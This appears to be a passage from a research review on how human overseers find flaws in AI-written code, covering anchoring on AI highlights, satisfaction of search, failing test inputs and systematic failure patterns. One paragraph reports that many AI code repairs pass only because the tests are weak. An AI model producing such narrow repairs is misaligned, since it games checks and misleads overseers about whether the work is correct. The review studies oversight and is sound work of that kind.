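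In one of Kunar's experiments, 20 students either saw the marks immediately or judged the scan without them, then saw the marks and judged it again. They missed significantly fewer tumours when they judged the scan first, especially when a mark was in the wrong place, and did not raise more false alarms. But judging first also gave them two looks at every scan, which could explain some of the improvement.

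In the other experiment, students made their own judgement first and could then choose whether to see the marks. They chose to see them for 34% of scans. They missed 32% of tumours, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but their false-alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%. Many answers in this experiment came in less than a fifth of a second, so some students can't have been searching properly.

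People can also miss a second abnormality when there are no marks. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search", which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* defines as being less likely to report a target after finding another than if that target had been there alone. The name comes from a 1960s theory that radiologists stopped searching because they felt satisfied with their first find. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* reports that when researchers tested the theory about 30 years later, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one.

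Other researchers proposed that a first find makes people look for more of the same kind, or that thinking about it uses up attention. Spadini and colleagues tested something very close to the first idea in code review. Their reminder effect fits it, but they found no clear drop in how many bugs of the other kind reviewers caught.

In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) found new support for the original theory. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and made three versions of each scene, one with a face that was easy to spot, one with a face that was hard to spot and one with both. They told 60 members of the public that a scene could contain up to two faces, and asked them to search 60 scenes in half an hour. A smaller group of radiologists did the same task.

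Both groups found the hard face less often when the easy one was present. Since the scenes were otherwise identical, the easy face must have caused the extra misses. The effect was largest among people who stopped searching soonest after finding the easy face. This is a correlation, but it suggests that stopping early explains a good part of the extra misses, at least when people are short of time.

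Hollingworth and colleagues also describe an experiment that helps explain why the earlier one found no difference in total time. Radiologists looked through chest scans made up of many slices, some with an extra, conspicuous abnormality added. They spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the added abnormality and 12 seconds less on the others, so their total time hardly changed. Similarly, the long reviews in Tufano and colleagues' experiment don't prove that developers searched the whole program, because they may have spent the time checking the AI's comments.

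The medical experiments show that both effects can happen, but they are a poor guide to how large the effects would be in code. A participant might spend a few seconds on a scan, whereas Tufano and colleagues' developers spent most of an hour on a program. A tumour is visible in one place, while a bug may depend on two distant pieces of code. Participants in the satisfaction-of-search experiments also found the first target themselves, but someone else often points out the first flaw to an overseer.

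Code has a large advantage over medical scans because, after a developer fixes the first bug, software can search the new version for another failing input. A radiologist can't remove the first tumour from a scan and rerun the software.

### A highlighted line or a failing input

A highlight shows a reviewer where to look, while a failing input shows what the program does wrong. For the hexadecimal bug, a highlight might fall on the 8 in the conversion line, and the reviewer then has to realise that it should be 16. A failing input shows that 255 becomes 377, and the reviewer has to find the line responsible. When the mistake is an omission, such as the missing century rule in the leap-year function, there may be no obvious line to highlight, but testing the year 1900 still exposes it.

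Highlights and failing inputs probably cause reviewers to miss different flaws. A highlight draws attention away from every line it doesn't cover. A failing input leads reviewers through the code that runs on it, so they might notice other mistakes there. But it gives them no reason to open code that doesn't run on that input, such as the Roman-numeral code. No experiment described here tested this by giving some reviewers a highlight and others a failing input.

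The value of a highlight also depends on how the software chooses it. Highlighting the code about which the language model was least certain works badly, according to *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025), because models are often uncertain about trivial choices, such as the name of a variable, and confident about wrong ones, such as a popular but unsafe function. The paper cites earlier research in which highlighting uncertain code was no better than highlighting nothing.

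Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, in *Generation Probabilities are Not Enough*, tried highlighting the code that people were most likely to edit. The highlights led the study's 30 participants to work faster and make more localised edits, and participants strongly preferred them. Localised edits are a good sign if the highlights cover every mistake, but otherwise they could mean that participants anchored on the highlights and missed mistakes elsewhere. Telling these apart would require planting a mistake outside the highlights.

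HILDE, the tool that Anaya González and colleagues built, highlights important choices in AI-written code, lists alternatives and explains how they differ. When the model chooses a weak way to protect passwords, for example, the programmer can see stronger ones and switch. Eighteen programmers, most of them students, wrote code with significantly fewer security flaws using HILDE than using an ordinary assistant. The experiment tested the highlights, alternatives and explanations together, so it can't show how much the highlights contributed.

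Developers of review tools already use this approach. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a tool that directs reviewers to particular regions of AI-written changes, based on the concerns that human reviewers tend to act on. Varying which regions such a tool marks would be a good way to test it for anchoring. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used this design to test the effect of a label saying that an AI had written the code. Each piece of code carried the label for some reviewers and not for others, so the code itself could not explain any difference between reviews with and without the label.

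### Repairing only the case shown

D'Antoni and colleagues warned that a student might treat a counterexample as a special case instead of working out the mistake behind it. Their automata experiment did not measure how often this happened. Students who fixed their automaton for one string at a time would need extra attempts, but students shown counterexamples did not make significantly more attempts.

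Danas and colleagues' tests of logic students provide more direct evidence. Among students who kept using the counterexamples they were given, those who banned only the smallest kind of loop outnumbered those who banned loops of every size. But no group learned about the loops from a written explanation, so the counterexamples may not be the cause.

Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, have designed an experiment that comes closer to measuring special-case repair. Participants repair security flaws in Python programs and can run visible tests as often as they like. After participants submit, the researchers run hidden tests that attack the same weakness in other ways. A "fake fix" keeps the program working normally but fails the security tests. A participant could produce one by hard-coding the expected answer.

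In a pilot with eight doctoral students, 2 of 16 repairs made by hand were fake fixes, compared with none of 16 made with an AI's help. This difference could easily be due to chance. Participants noticed that changing a single line was sometimes enough to make the visible tests pass.

The pilot can't show how often people repair only the case they have seen. Biolo and colleagues count a repair as fake if it fails any security test, including a visible one, so the two fake fixes may have been ordinary failures. Every participant could also run the visible tests, so no group learned about the flaw in another way. The main study, planned for 60 freelance developers, will also lack such a group because it compares working with and without an AI.

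AI systems also make narrow repairs, which matters because an overseer may give an AI a counterexample and ask it to fix the program. Biolo and colleagues cite an analysis of AI repairs on a well-known set of programming tasks, which found that 31% of the repairs that passed the tests did so because the tests were weak. An overseer who reran only the original failing input would accept such a repair.

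### Reviewing first and other remedies

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers review code themselves before they see an AI's review. Kunar's experiment supports this order, but it tested untrained readers on scans. Spadini and colleagues recommend showing human reviewers' comments from the start, because hiding them makes people spend time finding bugs that others have already found. Both recommendations may be right, since a single comment can remind a reviewer of something they would have overlooked, while a list of nine problems can take up much of their available time.

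Reviewing first also has a weakness. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and others in which people searched less of an image when they knew the software would show its marks afterwards, apparently relying on the marks to catch what they missed. An overseer who knows an AI's list is coming might likewise skim the code.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tried two versions of an AI reviewer at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One showed its review immediately, and the other answered developers' questions. Developers generally preferred the immediate review, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This preference, and the fact that the students looked at optional marks on only a third of scans, suggest that a company will have to build both steps into the process if it wants people to review first and then see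 the AI's findings.

Another possibility is to give people a fixed order in which to search. *Why we still miss breast cancers* advises radiologists to survey the whole scan systematically before concentrating on the first lesion. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't come from an experiment. In an earlier experiment on code, Spadini and others had developers read the changed tests before the changed program. These developers found as many defects in the program as other developers did and more in the tests, but fewer maintainability problems. The new order seems to have shifted their attention without increasing it.

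Showing reviewers several different failures should reduce anchoring, since each can lead them to a different part of the program. A second, different counterexample may have helped undergraduates in this way in the query experiment. Tufano and colleagues' complete review shows that people will accept a full list of flaws when given one. It also shows the limit of this remedy, since someone must first find all the flaws.

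Software that can find only one failure at a time can search again after every repair. The automata tool checked each new attempt against a correct solution, so a student who had fixed their answer for only one string would soon get another string that failed. An overseer without a correct solution can still hold back some of the failing inputs. If they know the leap-year function fails on both 1900 and 2100, they could show only 1900 to whoever repairs it, then test the repair on 2100.

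## Can a few failing cases reveal a systematic flaw?

A few failing cases can sometimes reveal a systematic flaw, but people who look at a set of failures often name the wrong pattern. In one experiment, students who saw 20 unsorted mistakes by an image-recognition model described a real weakness about a third of the time. They did better when software had first grouped similar mistakes. Failures found through a deliberate search also don't show how common such failures are, as a random sample would.

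### How many random tests it takes

Suppose a flaw affects a share p of all inputs, and an overseer tests n inputs drawn independently at random. Each test misses the flaw with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The leap-year function is wrong on 3 years in every 400, so p is 0.0075. If we test 100 random years, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.9925¹⁰⁰, or about 53%.

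| Share of inputs affected | Tests for a 50% chance of a failure | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.75% (the leap-year function) | 93 | 398 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

If a rare flaw affects a fraction p of inputs, an overseer needs about 3/p random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If n random tests all pass, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the flaw affects less than about 3/n of inputs. After a hundred passes in a row, a program could still be wrong on nearly 3% of inputs, about four times the leap-year function's error rate.

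These figures hold only if the overseer recognises every wrong result. The students who judged database queries by example gave the right answer only 72% of the time. An overseer who caught 72% of wrong leap-year results would need 554 tests instead of 398. If they also misjudged 28% of correct results, they would raise about 150 false alarms in those tests.

The inputs also have to come from the right population. If a company tests the function only on its customers' birth years, all after 1900, p is zero and the company will never see a failure. The function can still fail later, when someone enters a lease that runs past February 2100.

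### A failure somebody went looking for

A critic or a testing tool usually searches for a failure and reports the first one it finds. A search through 400 consecutive years will find a failing case whether the program is wrong about one year or 300. The case therefore proves that the failure rate p is above zero, but it is almost no evidence of how high p is.

Suppose an overseer thinks a flaw affects either 0.75% or 30% of inputs, and considers the two equally likely. If a single random test fails, the overseer should be about 98% sure that the flaw affects 30% of inputs, because a random test is 40 times as likely to fail at that rate. But if the failing case came from a thorough search, the odds should stay even, because the search would have found a failure at either rate.

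A record of the search can restore some of this information. Someone who tries random inputs until one fails will need 133 attempts on average for the leap-year function, but only three or four for a flaw that affects 30% of inputs. A tool could report the number of attempts next to the failing case. It would also have to report how it chose the inputs, since a tool designed to test calendar edge cases will try 1900 almost immediately.

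Even a large set of tests can give a misleading failure rate. Hamidi and colleagues started from 73,785 faulty programs written by language models, about half of which failed at least a third of their tests. But a language model had written many of those tests to expose differences from a correct program, so the same faults might affect a much smaller share of ordinary inputs.

### Guessing the pattern from a group of failures

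Software that recognises objects in photographs can fail systematically, for example by missing stop signs in snow. Its developers have to describe the pattern before they can choose a fix, such as collecting more snowy photographs. If they get the pattern wrong, they waste the effort and may make the software worse at something else.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often such guesses are right. Their 15 participants were computer science students with some background in machine learning. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs in which a model had to detect objects such as giraffes, trains or broccoli, and described where the model seemed to do badly. Some groups were random selections of the model's mistakes. The others came from Domino and PlaneSpot, two programs that look for clusters of similar images where the model makes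 many mistakes.

The researchers then gathered photographs matching each description and ran the model on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

| Source of the group | Photographs that fitted the description (of 20) | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 8.8 | 35% |
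| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Only the difference in correctness between Domino and the random mistakes is statistically significant. Students also found the groups from both programs easier to describe.

Descriptions that fitted the photographs well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the two programs' groups. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the programs look for mistakes. Suppose a model detects 90% of stop signs in any weather, and 200 of the photographs show stop signs in snow. The model will miss about 20 of those signs. If a program groups these 20 photographs, they will all fit the description "stop signs in snow", even though snow doesn't affect the model's accuracy. An overseer faces the same problem with a single failing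 case found by a search.

The students also often disagreed with one another. Three of them described each group, and their descriptions were equivalent for only a quarter of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. They agreed, for instance, that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

The experiment was small, and the researchers could not check 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found too few matching photographs. It also had no group that guessed without seeing failures, so some of the 35% may reflect what students already knew about difficult photographs rather than what they learned from the failures.

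Several students wanted to see more photographs, and one wanted to search for others to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was". Johnson and colleagues go further and suggest showing people cases that contradict their guess. Such a case would be a counterexample to the person's explanation rather than to the program. For example, someone who thinks the leap-year function fails on every century year would see that it is right about 2000.

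### Telling people the pattern

Someone who finds a systematic flaw can describe it to others in a sentence. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such descriptions on 225 crowd workers. Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the AI's answers with a warning, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", on any item of a type that the AI handled badly.

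The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. It got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only 3 of 10 items from two weak groups, such as similar species of woodpecker.

On the reviews and the birds, people who saw the AI's answers and the warnings were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone, while people who saw only the answers were not. But adding warnings to the answers did not significantly raise overall accuracy on any task, so the evidence that the warnings themselves help is weak. On the satellite images, people working alone already scored about 90%, which left little room for improvement.

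The clearest sign of a benefit comes from the woodpeckers. On their own, people could tell the two species apart. They did significantly worse when they saw the AI's mostly wrong answers, and recovered when they also saw the warning.

The warnings did not significantly help with either weak group of reviews. This is surprising because the task had only two possible answers, so anyone who learned that the AI was right 20% of the time could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override the AI. People may therefore fail to act on an accurate summary of a flaw unless it also includes advice on what to do.

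The experiment compared a summary of failures with no summary, so it can't show whether a few sample failures would have worked better. An overseer also can't count on having warnings like these, which were certain to be true because the researchers had planned the failures, and which appeared on exactly the items they applied to. One participant who got no warnings worked out the pattern from the cases, and wrote that the AI usually recognised the main type of bird but might get the subtype wrong.

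### Reading too much into one case

An overseer may also treat an unusual case as typical. Changing Minds' *Biased sampling* describes an experiment in which Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) gave readers a story about a woman on welfare. They told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare and others that she was atypical, and didn't tell the rest either way. The story affected opinions of welfare recipients in general, even among readers who had been told she was atypical.

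*The least likely of times* (2005) reports a more encouraging result. People asked to recall an example of some event tended to pick an unusual one, then made extreme forecasts of how they would feel about similar events. People asked specifically for an unusual example picked equally unusual ones but did not make extreme forecasts. They knew the example was unusual because they had chosen it for that reason, whereas Hamill and colleagues' readers had to take someone's word for it. An overseer who receives a counterexample from a tool is more like those readers, so being told that the failure is rare may not be enough. Neither experiment involved software.

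People can be especially unforgiving of mistakes by software. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people bet on the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human. The forecasts covered business students' performance or American states' rankings by air passengers. Before choosing, some participants saw 10 or 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results.

The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, and in the passenger task its average error was about half as large. But people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even though 83% of those who saw both the model's and a human's forecasts had seen the model do better. Seeing the model's forecasts significantly lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human's forecasts lowered confidence in the human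 in only one.

These participants had enough information to judge the model fairly, because they saw a random sample of its work rather than a single failure picked by a critic. Losing some confidence in it may have been reasonable if they had expected near-perfect forecasts, but betting on a worse forecaster was a mistake. Similarly, an overseer who sees the leap-year function fail should reject the function, but would be wrong to replace the AI that wrote it with a programmer who makes more mistakes.

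Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tested how seeing a single answer from a language model affects people's expectations of it. Survey participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions ranging from chemistry to moral philosophy.

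For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so they don't generalise from every answer they see. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. A program trained on the survey data predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a simple question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

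People can wrongly predict what a language model will get right because the tasks that are difficult for models differ from those that are difficult for people. Llama 2 correctly worked out which position a football player ended up in after several swaps, then failed an almost identical puzzle. People who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second one right.

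Vafa and colleagues also estimated how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1. For users who would accept a 50% chance of a mistake, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For users who wanted to be 99% sure, it scored lowest, although the eight scores were very close (0.379 to 0.392). The estimates use predicted expectations, not real decisions to use a model.

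All of these language models are old, and Vafa and colleagues predict that people's expectations will change as they learn more about what the models can do. The survey also showed people only one answer at a time, so we can't tell from it what they would conclude from three or four related failures, which an overseer looking for a systematic flaw would usually have.

### Finding whole families of failures

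An overseer can learn how far a failure extends by testing related inputs. Someone who has seen the leap-year function fail on 1900 could try the eight century years from 1600 to 2300. The function is wrong about six of them and right about 1600 and 2000, so these tests reveal both the pattern and its exceptions.

CheckList, a 2020 tool for testing language-processing software, creates sets of modified inputs to test basic logic and grammar, according to Cabrera and colleagues. A tester might write one sentence with a gap for a name or a food, have the tool fill the gap in many ways, and see how often the software misread the resulting sentences. AdaTest, a 2022 tool, used a language model to suggest new tests, while a person chose which ones to keep and explore further.

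Some families can be checked without knowing the right answer for each input. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. For example, the Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, so a leap-year function should give the same result for 1900 and 2300. Our faulty function passes this test because it is wrong about both years. Checking the total works better, because every 400-year period contains 97 leap years and the function counts 100. An overseer could find the flaw this way without knowing that 1900 was an exception, but they would need to know the right total.

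Language models can now write any number of tests, but the expected answers remain a weak point. Even when Hamidi and colleagues hid the faulty code and supplied inputs that triggered a fault, the tests caught at most 28.6% of faults for any combination of code-writing model and task collection. That result was for code written by GPT-5-mini, up from 1% with the original expected answers. With the most successful of three ways of selecting tests, the rate was below 10% in 14 of 20 combinations.

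These percentages include faults that none of the selected inputs triggered. In the best case, the inputs triggered about 77% of the faults, so the tests caught roughly 37% of the triggered faults. The researchers used relatively small models, and stronger ones may do better.

A large family of tests does not solve this problem, because a model that wrongly gives "true" as the expected answer for 1900 will probably do the same for 1700 and 1800. An overseer should check a few of the expected answers before relying on the tests.

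### Flaws with no single failing input

Some systematic flaws don't appear in any individual case. Jussim (2016) describes a lawsuit against the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s over gender bias in graduate admissions. The university had admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. No single rejected application could show this gap, since a fair system might have rejected it too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant gap of this size, an overseer would need a random sample of about 460 applicants of each sex.

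The totals were misleading as well. Within the departments they applied to, women were as likely as men to get in, or more likely. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. These imaginary figures for two departments produce the same totals:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to get into | 360 of 600 (60%) | 155 of 250 (62%) |
| Harder to get into | 80 of 400 (20%) | 195 of 750 (26%) |
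| Both together | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) |

Women do better in both departments, but most of them apply to the one that is harder to get into. An overseer needs a summary that shows each department separately to see this, because the bottom row alone suggests that women do worse.

If an AI made the admissions decisions, an overseer could also resubmit an application with only the applicant's gender changed, as with the surname on the loan application. But this test would miss an AI that penalised something more common among women, such as a career break. If the AI's decisions varied at random, a single changed decision could also be due to chance, and the overseer would have to go back to comparing rates.

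An experiment can also run perfectly and still fail to support its conclusion. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of research plans to test whether AI models can detect this problem. Each pair contained a plan from a published machine learning paper and a copy with a deliberate flaw, which usually changed only about 2% of the text. In about a fifth of the pairs, the flawed plan changed a second factor along with the one under test, so nobody could tell which caused the result. Other flawed plans gave one method an unfair advantage or measured the wrong thing.

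The best models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, picked the sounder plan both when it came first and when it came second in about 78% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers had removed pairs that the models found easy and estimated that only 86% of the pairs were valid, so the score partly reflects how they built the test.

The models' mistakes are a reason to be cautious about relying on their explanations. The models sometimes preferred a flawed plan because it was more specific or followed common practice. One even favoured a plan that leaked information about the right answers, on the grounds that it disclosed the leak. Ebadian and colleagues did not test how well human overseers judge such plans, or what would help them.

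A concrete case might still help if it describes a situation in which the conclusion is false but the experiment would support it anyway. Suppose researchers try 100 settings for their new method and five for the old one, then compare the best score of each. If the two methods were equally good and the scores varied only by chance, the new one would win about 95% of the time, because it would get 100 of the 105 chances at the top score. An overseer could check this by using the old method on both sides, with 100 attempts against five, and counting how often the side with 100 wins.
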